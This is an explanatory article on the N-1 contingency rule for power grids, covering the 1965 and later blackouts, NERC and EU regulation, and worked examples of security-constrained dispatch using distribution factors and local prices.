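# The N-1 security rule in power grid dispatch, and what it offers for bounding AI optimizers

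## What does the N-1 rule ask of a grid that is run at least cost?

The N-1 criterion requires an electricity grid to stay within its limits after the sudden loss of any single piece of equipment on an agreed list, such as a transmission line, a transformer or a generator. The name refers to a system of N components with one missing. The rule binds the system operator, which runs the transmission grid in real time and issues instructions to power stations. The practice began as a custom among engineers, and a series of blackouts from 1965 onward led much of the world to make it a legal duty.

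The system operator also has to keep costs down, so it sets the output of each power station by solving a cost minimization problem. The cheapest solution may load some lines so heavily that the grid could not cope with losing one of them. The N-1 criterion rules out such solutions, so the operator sometimes has to pay more to meet demand in order to be ready for a failure that does not happen on most days.

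### Balance, parallel paths and overloads

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators have to produce what customers draw at every moment. If demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators give up some of their rotational energy and slow down, which lowers the frequency of the alternating current. If supply exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises. Small deviations from the nominal frequency, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe, are routine, but large ones are dangerous. Commonwealth Associates' *Overview of the North American Electric Power System*, which reprints a primer from the US-Canada task force's report on the August 2003 blackout, describes vibrations that can damage turbine blades. It also describes automatic load shedding at very low frequencies, when relays cut off whole blocks of customers to save the rest of the system. The primer,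 which dates from 2004, attributes the need for constant balance to the lack of economical storage. Large batteries have since eased that constraint, but operators still have to dispatch them along with other plants to keep supply equal to demand.

The operator also cannot send power down a line of its choice. Current flows from generator to load along every available path at once, dividing in inverse proportion to each path's impedance, or opposition to alternating current. Suppose two paths join a power station to a city, and one has twice the impedance of the other. Of 300 megawatts (MW) sent, 200 will take the path with lower impedance and 100 will take the other. Some devices can steer flows, but they are too expensive for general use, according to the task force's primer. Operators reduce the flow on a line mainly by changing how much particular generators produce.

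If the easier path fails, all 300 MW shifts immediately and automatically to the other one. If that path can safely carry only 250 MW, it starts to overheat. The metal of an overhead line stretches as it warms, so the line sags. If it sags close enough to a tree, current jumps the gap, and protective relays disconnect the line. Its flow then moves to the remaining lines, some of which may exceed their own limits and trip in turn. Engineers call this a cascade. According to Kekatos's university lecture slides, *Secure Power System Operation*, a cascade takes between a few minutes and an hour to cross an entire system operator's territory.

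A line takes time to heat up, so it can carry more for a few minutes than it can all day. Operators therefore commonly use a normal rating, which is the flow a line may carry indefinitely, and an emergency rating, which is the higher flow it may carry for a short time after a failure. Hot, still weather lowers a line's actual capacity, because wind and cool air carry heat away.

The grid also has limits other than heat. Voltage has to stay within a band, and operators control it largely through reactive power. This is the part of alternating-current power that sustains electric and magnetic fields in equipment, and it is hard to send over long distances. Generators also have to stay synchronized with one another. Engineers express these voltage and stability limits as a maximum power transfer over a line or group of lines, so operators can treat them much like thermal ratings in daily operation.

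### Economic dispatch

Economic dispatch means choosing the output of each running power station to meet demand at the lowest total cost. Which stations will run is decided earlier, usually a day ahead. The simplest form of the problem has two kinds of constraint: total output must equal total demand, and each station's output must stay between its minimum and maximum.

Two generators are enough to show what the solution looks like. A generator's marginal cost is the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour. Suppose the first generator's marginal cost starts at $20 and rises by 5 cents with every megawatt of output, the second's starts at $30 and rises at the same rate, and demand is 500 MW. If each produces 250 MW, their marginal costs are $32.50 and $42.50, so moving one megawatt of output from the second generator to the first saves about $10 an hour. Each further megawatt moved saves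 less, until the first generator produces 350 MW and the second 150 MW. Both marginal costs are then $37.50, and moving more output saves nothing. The full shift saves $500 an hour. Whenever the marginal costs differ, moving some output to the generator with the lower one saves money, so the cheapest split is where they are equal, unless a generator has reached its maximum or minimum output.

In a wholesale market, generating companies state their costs as offers, and the operator accepts them starting with the cheapest. *Optimization, Control, and Markets* (2026), lecture slides adapted in part from the power engineer Daniel Kirschen, works through an example with four companies and 750 MW of demand. The last offer needed to meet demand is $40 per megawatt-hour, and everyone trades at that price.

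That single price applies only if the network imposes no limit. The slides then divide the same companies between a western and an eastern region connected by one line. The cheapest dispatch produces 400 MW in the west, where demand is only 225 MW, so 175 MW has to flow east. If the line can carry only 50 MW, the operator must cut western output by 125 MW and raise eastern output by the same amount, replacing cheap western offers with more expensive eastern ones. The price falls to $30 in the west and rises to $90 in the east. Based on the companies' offers, producing the same 750 MW now costs $3,250 an hour more.

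### From limits that hold now to limits that would still hold

In that example, nothing has failed, and the operator keeps the line within its rating. The N-1 criterion also applies the limits to the grid that would be left after a failure.

A contingency is the sudden loss of a piece of equipment, and the contingency list contains those the operator has undertaken to survive. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's rulebook for running transmission grids, defines the N-1 criterion as the rule that the elements still in operation after a contingency must be able to accommodate the new situation without violating the operational security limits. Operators must simulate the contingencies on their lists at least once every 15 minutes. The grid is in the "normal state" if every limit holds now and would still hold after any listed loss, allowing for the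 countermeasures available. It is in the "alert state" if every limit holds now but some listed loss would break one despite those countermeasures. A grid can therefore violate the criterion while every customer has power and every meter reads within range.

North American engineers have often described the same rule as a duty to withstand the "worst single contingency". The phrase is slightly misleading, because there is seldom one worst case for the whole grid. The loss that most overloads one line may relieve another, and losing a generator threatens frequency in a way that losing a line may not. Operators therefore keep a list of contingencies and simulate all of them repeatedly.

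### Two circuits of 400 MW

The standard example comes from the textbook by Wood, Wollenberg and Sheblé, and Kekatos reproduces it. A cheap generator supplies a distant load over two parallel circuits, each limited to 400 MW. A more expensive generator sits next to the load.

Economic dispatch alone sends 500 MW from the cheap generator. With both circuits working, each carries 250 MW, well below its 400 MW limit. But if one trips, the other has to carry all 500 MW, which is 100 MW over its limit. It will probably trip too, leaving the load with no supply.

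The secure dispatch sends 400 MW, or 200 MW on each circuit. If one circuit trips, the other carries all 400 MW and stays in service. The operator buys the remaining 100 MW from the local generator. If local power costs $20 a megawatt-hour more, this precaution costs $2,000 an hour, whether or not a circuit ever fails. Security-constrained dispatch adds the limits that would apply after a failure to the cost minimization, so the calculation itself rules out the 500 MW solution.

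The N-1 rule restricts connections with few circuits the most. Two identical 400 MW circuits could physically carry 800 MW, but the rule lets the operator use only half of that. With three such circuits, the operator could use 800 MW out of 1,200, and with ten, nine-tenths of the capacity.

The emergency rating relaxes this requirement somewhat. Suppose each circuit could carry 450 MW for half an hour. The operator might then send 450 MW and count on reducing the flow to 400 MW within half an hour of a failure. This is a common reading of the criterion. Commonwealth Associates' reprint describes a secure grid as one that would generally be within its *emergency* ratings after the worst single loss.

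Spare capacity on the lines does not help if the cheap generator itself fails and leaves the load 400 MW short. To cover such a loss, the operator keeps reserve, which is generating capacity held back to replace a lost unit quickly. Kekatos sorts reserve by speed: some of it regulates output continuously, "spinning" reserve responds within 10 minutes, and "non-spinning" reserve responds within 30. Reserve costs money even when it is idle, because a station that holds back 100 MW cannot sell that power. It must also be in the right place. In the two-circuit case, no amount of spare capacity beside the cheap generator could make up for the loss of both circuits.

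### After the first failure, and before it

The secure dispatch protects the load against the loss of one circuit, but once that circuit has tripped, the grid may no longer meet the criterion. One circuit now carries 400 MW, and if it failed, the load would lose all of that supply at once. The operator has to find enough local reserve to cover the import, or reduce the import to what the reserve can cover. The European Commission requires the operator to restore the normal state "as soon as possible" and to test the next failure from the damaged grid's new baseline. North American operating policy at the time of the 2003 blackout set a deadline of 30 minutes.

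Planning a grid to be N-1 secure is a separate task from operating it securely. Planners look years ahead and check whether there will be enough lines and power stations to make a secure dispatch possible. In the two-circuit case, a planner could propose a third circuit, after which 500 MW from the cheap generator would pass the test easily. The operator on duty can only rearrange what is in service that day. A well-planned grid may therefore be insecure on a given afternoon because a circuit is out for maintenance or because the dispatch loads the available circuits too heavily. An operator can often run a weak grid securely by paying for enough local generation.

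### What the rule does not promise

N-1 protection covers only the failures on the contingency list. European operators sort contingencies into ordinary, exceptional and out-of-range ones. An exceptional contingency is the simultaneous loss of several elements from a common cause, such as two lines on the same towers disabled by a single lightning strike. The operator must add it to the list when the weather or the state of the grid makes it much more likely, or when its impact would be high. A "single" failure on the list can therefore remove two lines. Out-of-range contingencies stay off the list. A few parts of the North American grid, including some around dense cities, follow a stricter N-2 standard and can withstand the loss of two facilities at once.

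The rule may also fail to protect the grid against a second failure within minutes of the first, because the European Commission exempts operators from it during switching and for as long as they need to prepare and carry out countermeasures. Operators are also exempt where the consequences of a failure would stay local, unless a member state decides otherwise, so a town at the end of a single line can lose its supply without anyone breaking the rule.

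The check every 15 minutes also doesn't show whether generators would stay in step after a disturbance, or whether voltage would hold through it. Those questions require a different and more demanding study. European operators must do one at least once a year, and more often where stability limits are close to thermal limits or are reached first.

Finally, the simulations start from a computed estimate of the grid's current state, and they can be no more accurate than that estimate. If the estimate includes a line that has already tripped, a test that removes one other line misses that the grid would be without two, so a pass means little. The Commission requires real-time data to be "sufficiently accurate to allow the convergence of load-flow calculations". That is a modest standard, since a calculation can converge on flows that are wrong.

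## How did blackouts turn the rule from custom into law?

The move toward a legal duty began with the blackout that struck the northeastern United States and Ontario on the evening of November 9, 1965. The Federal Power Commission (1965), which investigated it for the president, found that it covered 80,000 square miles and affected about 30 million people, some for a few minutes and others for more than half a day. A US-Canada task force later put the lost demand at more than 20,000 MW. The blackout started when a protective relay disconnected a line because the power flowing through it had reached a level set by its owner, which the grid's operators did not know. The investigators found no sabotage or broken equipment at the origin.

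### A relay set at 375 megawatts

The Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant, on the Ontario side of the Niagara River, sent power north to the Toronto area over five 230-kilovolt (kV) lines. In 1951 the utility, Ontario Hydro, had fitted these lines with backup relays, which disconnect a line if the main protection fails to clear a short circuit. In 1956 a circuit breaker failed to open after a short circuit, and the plant lost all its generation. Ontario Hydro reviewed its backup protection, and in January 1963 it modified the relays so that they would also detect faults farther down the lines. This required a sensitive setting, so the utility set the relays to disconnect a line at about 375 MW, well below the lines' capacity but well above their load at the time.

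By late 1965 the flows had grown. Breakdowns at a new steam plant had left Ontario short of generation, so it was importing more power from the United States, and winter demand was rising. The average flow on one of the five lines reached 356 MW. At 5:16:11 p.m. an ordinary fluctuation raised the flow to the relay's setting, and the relay disconnected the line. Its power shifted to the other four lines, pushing each above its own relay's setting, and all four tripped within about two and a half seconds.

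If the five lines were equally loaded at 356 MW, losing one would have left about 445 MW on each of the others. That may well have been within the lines' physical capacity, which the Federal Power Commission described as "considerably above" 375 MW. But the relays were set at 375 MW, so four lines could carry only 1,500 MW, and an N-1 secure dispatch would have held each of the five to 300 MW. An operator who tested the loss of a line against the capacity of the wires could have approved a dispatch in which that loss would have tripped the rest.

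About 1,500 MW that had been serving Ontario surged south and east through New York State. The generators at Niagara sped up and fell out of step with the rest of the grid. Less than a second after the last line to Toronto opened, relays also opened the two 345 kV lines that formed the state's main east-west route. Within four seconds of the first trip, the region had split into four electrically separate areas.

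New York City and most of New England still had power, but their systems were now connected to a part of upstate New York that was short by about 1,100 MW. Their spinning reserve of about 1,650 MW was nominally enough to cover the shortfall, but most of it was in steam plants, which need time to burn more fuel and raise more steam. Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility, had about a third of its reserve in a single very large generator, which could add only 110 MW before the system collapsed. As the frequency fell, the pumps that supplied the boilers slowed down, which reduced output further. Staff and automatic controls shut down one plant after another to prevent permanent damage.

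Consolidated Edison's operator had the authority to cut off some customers or disconnect from neighboring systems, but no standing instructions on the grid frequency at which to do so. About 12 minutes after the relay opened the first line, most of southern New York and lower New England was dark. Restarting was slow because few utilities had given their large plants an independent source of starting power. Utilities had not thought it credible that they would lose their whole system and all its connections.

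Planners had prepared for a similar failure at the St. Lawrence hydroelectric plant, on the same grid and also on the border, where they had treated the loss of the lines to Canada as a "reasonable contingency". When the lines out of the plant tripped that evening, automatic equipment disconnected five of its 16 generators, and the rest kept supplying nearby factories and towns. But nobody had anticipated the simultaneous loss of the five lines north from Niagara.

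### What engineers already tested before 1965

Utilities were already studying single failures before the blackout. In an appendix on planning practice, the Federal Power Commission described how planners simulated the future grid on a digital computer and tested whether it would work with equipment out of service. They then added "more severe but credible incidents" and reinforced the design where it failed. They also simulated the first second after a short circuit or a sudden loss of generation to see whether the generators would stay in step.

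Some grids had passed such tests in practice. In January 1964 high winds blew sheet metal into a substation in Kentucky and cut off 1,250 MW of generation from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. Neighboring systems immediately supplied 1,175 MW, and the authority replaced the whole loss from its own plants within four and a half minutes. Only some industrial customers fed directly from the damaged site lost power.

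The industry lacked a common list of failures that every connected utility had to survive. Each company or pool of companies decided which incidents were credible. The commission said that "fully coordinated" pools did thorough studies and that the northeastern utilities were not yet such a pool. Its account therefore shows that the single-failure test existed, but not how widely utilities applied it.

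The shared rules for daily operation were also loose. They came from the North American Power Systems Interconnection Committee (NAPSIC), a utility organization whose guides were voluntary. Its Operating Guide No. 9, which the commission reprinted, dated from July 1964. It told operators to keep the interconnected grid together in an emergency if they could, and to relieve overloaded lines between systems. It also warned that an outage might overload the lines carrying a utility's imported power, and said utilities should recognize this when arranging imports. It did not name the contingencies that utilities had to be able to withstand.

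No government agency filled the gap. The commission told the president that it had "no specific responsibility" for the reliability of the interstate power industry. It also noted that blackouts had happened outside the Northeast. In January 1965 a wire worked loose during maintenance at a dam in South Dakota, and the resulting failure cut power to about 2 million people across most of Iowa and parts of five other states.

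### Regional councils and a failed bill

In January 1966, utilities in the Northeast set up the Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC). IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2017) describes it as the first of up to ten regional councils whose members pledged to observe common criteria. NPCC's members were still preparing their criteria when another large blackout hit the neighboring PJM pool, which covered Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, on June 5, 1967.

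The commission's chairman, Lee White, gave senators a preliminary account the next day, recorded in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Mid-Atlantic Power Failure of June 5, 1967* (1967). The blackout had cut off about 13 million people and roughly 10,000 MW of supply. The trouble seemed to have started with a fault on a single 230 kV line in Pennsylvania. When that line opened, a control system automatically disconnected a pumped-storage plant producing 440 MW, to keep its output from surging onto other lines. Utilities had installed the system as a temporary measure until a larger line was ready. White said the disconnection created the disturbance that led to the collapse, whereas disconnecting generators at the St. Lawrence plant in 1965 had kept the rest of that plant running. Only one of the pool's 12 members had equipment to shed load automatically.

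White also told the committee that a dozen or more disturbances had occurred in other parts of the country since the 1965 blackout. Some newspapers were asking whether utilities had connected too many systems. White argued for stronger connections, saying that neighboring systems routinely covered failures that customers never noticed. *SPS Effects On Electric Industry* (1977), a study of solar power satellites by the consultancy A.D. Little, reports that the two blackouts led the industry to ask whether its planning criteria were correct and whether to strengthen interconnections or eliminate them.

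The administration sent Congress a reliability bill within days of White's testimony. In July the commission published a three-volume report with 34 recommendations. *Prevention of power failures* (Friedlander, 1968) summarized them as a call for coordinated planning and operation. Congress did not pass the bill, but the proposal encouraged the industry to create its own council, according to NERC's *Milestones*, a chronology by the body that now writes the North American standards. On June 1, 1968, utilities founded the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC), with nine regional organizations under it. NERC maintained the regional planning guides, while NAPSIC kept its separate operating guides until it joined NERC in 1980. Compliance with both sets of guides was voluntary.

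NPCC's members adopted their written criteria on September 20, 1967. The seventh revision, *Basic Criteria for Design and Operation Of Interconnected Power Systems* (2004), required that no listed contingency cause the loss or unintended separation of a major part of the system. The list included the most severe kind of short circuit on any generator, line or transformer, and the loss of any of these without a short circuit. It also included events that remove more than one element, such as simultaneous short circuits on two lines that share towers. Within 30 minutes of any contingency, operators had to adjust the grid to prepare for the next one, if necessary by cutting off customers.

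These criteria allowed a smaller safety margin when supply was short. If an area could not meet its demand within normal limits, its operator could declare an emergency. The operator then had to guard only against the fault or loss of a single element, and could run lines up to their emergency ratings before anything had failed. In severe weather, by contrast, operators were supposed to consider running the grid more cautiously than usual.

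NPCC assigned no probabilities to the failures on its transmission list, although the same document used probability to set generating capacity. Each area needed enough capacity that a shortage would force it to disconnect customers on no more than one day in ten years, on average. For the network, engineers decided which failures to include, and the grid had to survive all of them.

### From peer pressure to fines

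The voluntary system lasted almost four decades. A blackout in New York City in July 1977 led Congress to let the federal government propose reliability standards, but those too would have been voluntary, and the government never proposed any. In 1987 NERC rewrote its operating guides as policies that distinguished what utilities "shall" do from what they "should" do, but it had no means of enforcing them.

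NERC's board concluded in 1992 that compliance should be mandatory. *Challenges Remain 50 Years After the Great Northeast Blackout*, an article in the electric cooperatives' magazine Colorado Country Life, describes compliance as "inconsistent" by the late 1990s but gives no figures. After two large blackouts in the western United States in 1996, some utilities there signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain standards. In 1997 a Department of Energy task force and a panel appointed by NERC both recommended mandatory rules, and both linked the need to growing competition. A utility that holds back power to protect the grid bears the cost itself while its neighbors share the benefit, and peer pressure is a weaker restraint when those neighbors are also competitors.

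In 1999, NERC and NPCC began a yearly program to monitor compliance, according to Hydro-Québec's *Regulation of power system reliability in North America*. Ontario went further in May 2002 by making NERC's policies and standards enforceable. But in August 2003, much of the province lost power in a blackout that began when heavily loaded lines in Ohio sagged into trees. The blackout affected 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

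Soon after the blackout, NERC's president, Michehl Gent, told ENR that "either somebody broke the rules" or the rules were wrong (*Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*). Legal penalties address only the first possibility. Even so, the US-Canada task force that investigated the blackout concluded in 2004 that its most important recommendation was for the US government to make reliability standards mandatory and enforceable.

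NERC had already begun making its rules auditable in November 2004, when it converted its operating policies, planning standards and compliance requirements into 90 measurable standards, known as Version 0. The Energy Policy Act of 2005, signed that August, provided for a single "electric reliability organization" to write and enforce standards under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the successor to the Federal Power Commission. FERC gave NERC that role in 2006 and approved a first set of 83 standards in March 2007. They became enforceable on June 18, 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

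The law mainly added audits and penalties to rules that had grown out of the industry's own guides. NERC, which renamed itself the North American Electric Reliability Corporation that year, was still an industry-based body, but it now acted under a government regulator.

Continental Europe followed a similar path. Its grid operators first set out the criterion in an operating handbook, which they made binding on one another by contract in 2005. The EU regulation of 2017 turned the duty into law.

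### What the North American rules now require

NERC's planning standard, TPL-001, requires planners to simulate the grid in future years, both with everything in service and under seven categories of failure. The grid must remain stable in every case, with no cascade. The categories differ mainly in whether a plan may rely on deliberately cutting off customers who would still be connected after the failure.

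| Category | What the planner simulates | May the plan rely on cutting off other customers? |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing has failed | No |
| P1 | Loss of one generator, line, transformer, shunt device or pole of a direct-current line | No, with a narrow exception |
| P2 | One event at a line section, substation busbar or circuit breaker | Generally not above 300 kV; often yes below |
| P3 | Loss of a generator, then adjustments, then a P1 loss | No, with a narrow exception |
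| P4 | A fault, and a circuit breaker that sticks | Generally not above 300 kV; yes below |
| P5 | A fault, and the failure of a protection component that has no duplicate | Not above 300 kV; yes below |
| P6 | Loss of a line, transformer or similar element, then adjustments, then another such loss | Yes |
| P7 | Loss of two adjacent circuits on shared towers, or of both poles of a direct-current line | Yes |

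P1 is the simplest form of the N-1 criterion. P3 and P6 cover what engineers call N-1-1, two separate losses with time to adjust in between. Planners must also study extreme events, such as the loss of an entire power station or substation. The grid does not have to survive these, but if a simulation shows a cascade, planners must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful.

Separate standards require the operators on duty to assess the state of the grid, including the effects of possible contingencies, at least once every 30 minutes. Exceeding some limits could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or a cascade over a wide area. If the grid exceeds one of these limits, the operator must bring it back within a time set for that limit, of at most 30 minutes. After the sudden loss of a large generator, the body responsible for balancing supply and demand normally has 15 minutes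 to restore the balance.

Other standards address the mistake behind the 1965 blackout. The owner of a line must rate it by its most limiting piece of equipment, relays included. Owners must also generally set relays on important lines not to trip below 150 percent of the line's highest seasonal rating. An operator who stays within the stated rating should therefore not run into a hidden lower limit, if the owner has recorded the settings correctly.

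Regions may be stricter than NERC. The New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC) adds tougher items to NPCC's table of contingencies. Its planners must show that the grid could lose any critical line, transformer or generator, be adjusted for up to 30 minutes, and then withstand any event in the single-event category. That category includes the loss of two circuits on shared towers. The listed permitted adjustments are using ten-minute reserve and using devices that steer power flows. They do not include cutting off customers, which TPL-001 allows in many double failures.

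Parts of New York City's network must withstand a second contingency. Lightning started the 1977 blackout, and when thunderstorms approach, the state's operator also runs certain overhead lines serving the city as though one had already failed.

### Who writes the contingency list

In North America the national standards set a minimum, and regional bodies add to it. Each reliability coordinator, an organization that oversees the grid across a wide area, must specify the contingencies that operators in its area will test. The list must include the loss of any single generator, line, transformer, shunt device or direct-current pole, and the coordinator may add multiple failures. For planners, TPL-001 fixes the categories of contingency, but they choose the cases within each category that they expect to be most severe, and they must be able to explain the choice.

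Changing the minimum standard is slow. NERC drafts a revision, industry members vote on it, and FERC must approve it before it takes effect in the United States. FERC can send a standard back or order NERC to address a problem, but it cannot write the standard itself. The companies that must pay for security therefore have a large say in the rule's wording.

Removing an item from a regional list is harder than adding one. NPCC let its members ignore the loss of two circuits on a shared tower if the circuits shared towers only at substation entrances, and on no more than five towers at each. For any similar exemption, a utility had to apply to a regional committee, which decided case by case. New York has the same rule, but the NYSRC executive committee decides. An addition may not need a committee's approval. Under NPCC (2015), a company that learns of a failure outside the main grid that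 would do significant harm beyond its local area must design or operate its system to withstand it.

The EU leaves more to each system operator, which draws up the list for its own area. The operator must include failures on neighboring grids that could endanger its own, and tell those neighbors which ones it has included. Operators must also keep their lists consistent with one another, under a method that they drafted jointly and that ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, approved in 2019.

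## How is the rule written into the dispatch calculation?

Security-constrained dispatch adds the post-failure limits to the cost minimization. In 1962 the French engineer Jacques Carpentier extended economic dispatch to include the physics and limits of the network. Engineers now call the resulting problem optimal power flow, and FERC's *Optimal Power Flow and Formulation Papers* dates it to that year. Alsac and Stott (1974), in *Optimal Load Flow with Steady-State Security*, added constraints for outages to an existing method of solving it. Stott, Alsac and Monticelli (1987), in *Security analysis and optimization*, defined a secure power system as one with a low probability of blackout or equipment damage. The standard constraints contain no probabilities, however, so a listed outage restricts the dispatch equally whether engineers expect it every year or once in a century.

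### Building the problem in stages

The unknowns are the outputs of the running generators, p₁, p₂ and so on. The calculation keeps the objective and the two constraints of simple economic dispatch.

The next stage adds the network. A bus is a point where lines, generators or loads connect. The flow on a line depends on the voltages at its two ends, and in particular on the difference between their angles, which measure how far one alternating voltage runs ahead of the other. The exact equations are nonlinear, so dispatch software normally uses an approximation called DC power flow. The name is misleading, because the grid still runs on alternating current. The approximation holds every voltage at its nominal size, ignores losses and reactive power, and assumes that the angle differences are small. The flow from bus i to bus j is then

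flow = (θᵢ − θⱼ) ÷ x

where θ is the voltage angle at each bus and x is the line's reactance, the main part of its impedance. At every bus, generation minus load must equal the net flow out.

These equations are linear, so the operator can eliminate the angles and write each line's flow as a weighted sum of what generators inject and loads withdraw. The weights come from power transfer distribution factors, or PTDFs. A PTDF is the share of a transfer between two buses that passes over a particular line. If sending 100 MW from one bus to another adds 30 MW to a line, the PTDF is 0.3. In the linear model, PTDFs depend on the network's layout and reactances but not on its loading, so the operator can calculate them once and reuse them until a line goes in or out of service.

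With the flows in this form, each line limit is a simple inequality. If the cost of each extra megawatt does not fall as a generator produces more, the problem is also convex, so a dispatch that no small change can make cheaper is the cheapest possible. Solvers can find it quickly even for a large grid.

### Predicting the flows after an outage

The last stage needs the flows that would follow each failure. A line outage distribution factor, or LODF, is the share of a lost line's flow that moves to another line. If line k trips, the new flow on line l is

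flow on l after the outage = flow on l before + LODF × flow on k before

Kekatos derives the factor by pretending that line k stays in service. Imagine injecting extra power at one end of the line and withdrawing the same amount at the other. Choose the amount so that the flow on the line exactly equals it. All the extra power then passes over line k, and the rest of the grid is in the same state as if neither the line nor the extra power existed. The required amount is the line's original flow divided by (1 − PTDF of line k), and line l picks up its own share. Hence

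LODF = PTDF of line l ÷ (1 − PTDF of line k)

where both PTDFs are for a transfer between the two ends of line k.

The formula fails if line k is the only connection between two parts of the grid. All of the transfer then uses line k, so its PTDF is 1 and the formula divides by zero. PyPSA's *Contingencies*, part of the manual for an open-source grid modeling program, warns users to treat this case separately, because each part has to balance its own supply and demand after the split.

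The complete problem for line outages is therefore:

- Minimize the total cost of generation.
- Keep total output equal to total demand.
- Keep each generator between its minimum and maximum.
- Keep the present flow on each line within its normal rating.
- For every listed outage, keep the predicted flow on each remaining line within its emergency rating.

This version is preventive because it keeps generator outputs the same before and after an outage. A corrective version lets the outputs change after each outage, within limits on how fast generators can respond.

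### Three buses and three lines

Suppose three identical lines join buses 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle. Bus 1 has a generator that costs $20 per megawatt-hour. Bus 3 has a generator that costs $60 and a load of 300 MW. Bus 2 has neither generation nor load. Either generator could serve the whole load. Every line has a normal rating of 200 MW, and the emergency ratings are 240 MW on line 1-2 and 260 MW on the other two.

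Without the outage constraints, the cheap generator supplies all 300 MW for $6,000 an hour. The direct path to bus 3 has half the reactance of the path through bus 2, so it carries two-thirds of the power. Line 1-3 carries 200 MW, which is its normal rating, and the other two lines carry 100 MW each. The PTDFs for a transfer from bus 1 to bus 3 are 2/3 on line 1-3 and 1/3 on each of the others.

If line 1-3 tripped, the LODF for line 1-2 would be 1/3 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 1, so all of the lost line's flow would move to line 1-2. Line 1-2 would then carry 100 + 200 = 300 MW, 60 MW above its emergency rating. In Kekatos's derivation, the imaginary transfer is 200 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 600 MW, and a third of it adds the same 200 MW to line 1-2.

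With three possible outages and two remaining lines each time, the operator has six flows to check:

| Line lost | Remaining line | Emergency rating (MW) | Flow if bus 1 sends 300 MW | Flow if bus 1 sends 240 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3 | 1-2 | 240 | 300 | 240 |
| 1-3 | 2-3 | 260 | 300 | 240 |
| 1-2 | 1-3 | 260 | 300 | 240 |
| 1-2 | 2-3 | 260 | 0 | 0 |
| 2-3 | 1-3 | 260 | 300 | 240 |
| 2-3 | 1-2 | 240 | 0 | 0 |

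Any single outage leaves one path from bus 1 to bus 3, which must carry all of the cheap generator's output. The tightest limit is the 240 MW on line 1-2 after the loss of line 1-3. The secure dispatch therefore takes 240 MW from bus 1 and 60 MW from bus 3, at a cost of $4,800 + $3,600 = $8,400 an hour. The security rule adds $2,400 an hour, or 40 percent. The limit on line 1-2 causes all of this extra cost, even though the line carries only 80 MW when nothing has failed.

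The shadow price of a constraint is the cost saved by loosening it by one unit. Raising line 1-2's emergency rating from 240 to 241 MW would let the operator replace one more megawatt of $60 power with $20 power, so the shadow price is $40 per MW for each hour. That price holds until the rating reaches 260 MW, when the other limits in the table also bind and raising this rating alone saves nothing more.

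The example leaves out generator failures. To cover the failure of the generator at bus 1, the operator would need at least 240 MW of deliverable reserve. In a full calculation, the operator would schedule this reserve together with energy. To predict flows after a generator fails, Kekatos divides the lost output among the remaining generators in fixed shares and applies the PTDFs to each share.

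### Finding the constraints that matter

The number of outage constraints grows roughly with the square of the number of lines. The triangle has six, but a grid with several thousand lines has millions. Very few affect the dispatch at any one time, so operators avoid putting them all into the optimization.

Control centers first estimate the state of the grid from a stream of meter readings, some of them late or wrong. The state estimator finds the voltages and angles that best fit all the readings together and flags the readings that fit badly. Contingency analysis then applies each listed outage to the estimated state and ranks the results by how badly they would break a limit. In a 1992 overview, Lauby, Wollenberg and Wrubel already considered this kind of screening practical for static security, meaning whether the grid would be within its limits after it had settled. They wanted better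 screening measures, particularly for the disturbance before the grid settles.

The dispatch calculation follows a similar cycle. The software first solves the problem without the outage constraints, uses the LODFs to predict the flows after every listed outage, and adds constraints for the violations it finds. It then solves the problem again and repeats the checks, because the new dispatch may overload a different line. It stops when the checks find no violations.

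In the triangle, the first pass gives 300 MW from bus 1 and finds four violations, the worst being a 60 MW overload of line 1-2. Adding that constraint alone reduces bus 1's output to 240 MW, and the second pass finds no violations. In a convex problem, this shortcut still gives an optimal solution. If the cheapest solution under a few constraints also satisfies all the others, no cheaper solution to the full problem can exist. The shortcut works only if the final pass checks every listed outage, even though most of them never enter the optimization.

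According to the NEOS Guide's *Optimal Power Flow*, many system operators solve the dispatch problem every five minutes. Demand, wind output and solar output change between runs, and if a line has tripped, the operator also needs new PTDFs and LODFs.

When the outage constraints would take too much computation, modelers sometimes limit every line to a fixed share of its rating. PyPSA's manual gives 70 percent as an example. In the triangle, this would limit line 1-3 to 140 MW and the cheap generator to 210 MW. The dispatch would be secure but cost $9,600 an hour, $1,200 more than necessary. In the earlier case of two parallel 400 MW circuits, the same margin would allow 280 MW on each, so losing one would put 560 MW on the other, above its 400 MW rating. A uniform margin can therefore be wasteful on one grid and unsafe on another because, unlike the outage constraints, it doesn't account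 for how each grid would redistribute its flows.

### How a limit sets local prices

Many markets set a separate price at each bus, equal to the cost of supplying one more megawatt there. In the secure three-bus dispatch, another megawatt at bus 1 would come from the cheap generator, so the price there is $20. Another megawatt at bus 3 would have to come from the local generator, so the price there is $60.

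The price at bus 2 is also $60, three times the price at bus 1, even though both of bus 2's lines are lightly loaded and the cheap generator is one line away. If line 1-3 tripped, all the cheap generator's output would have to leave over line 1-2, including any power meant for bus 2. The dispatch has to allow for that failure in advance, so the generator at bus 3 must supply any extra megawatt used at bus 2.

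For a larger grid, the operator calculates each price from a reference price and the shadow prices of the binding constraints:

local price = reference price − sum of (shift factor × shadow price)

A bus's shift factor is the change in the constrained flow when one more megawatt enters at that bus and leaves at the reference bus. With bus 3 as the reference, bus 1 has a shift factor of 1 for the binding constraint, so its price is $60 − $40 = $20. Bus 2 has a shift factor of 0, so its price is $60. In practice, operators may also include a component for losses in the price.

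If all trades take place at these prices, the load pays $18,000 an hour and the two generators receive $8,400. The remaining $9,600 is congestion revenue, equal to the 240 MW limit multiplied by its $40 shadow price. This is four times the $2,400 that security adds to production costs, so congestion revenue does not measure the cost of security.

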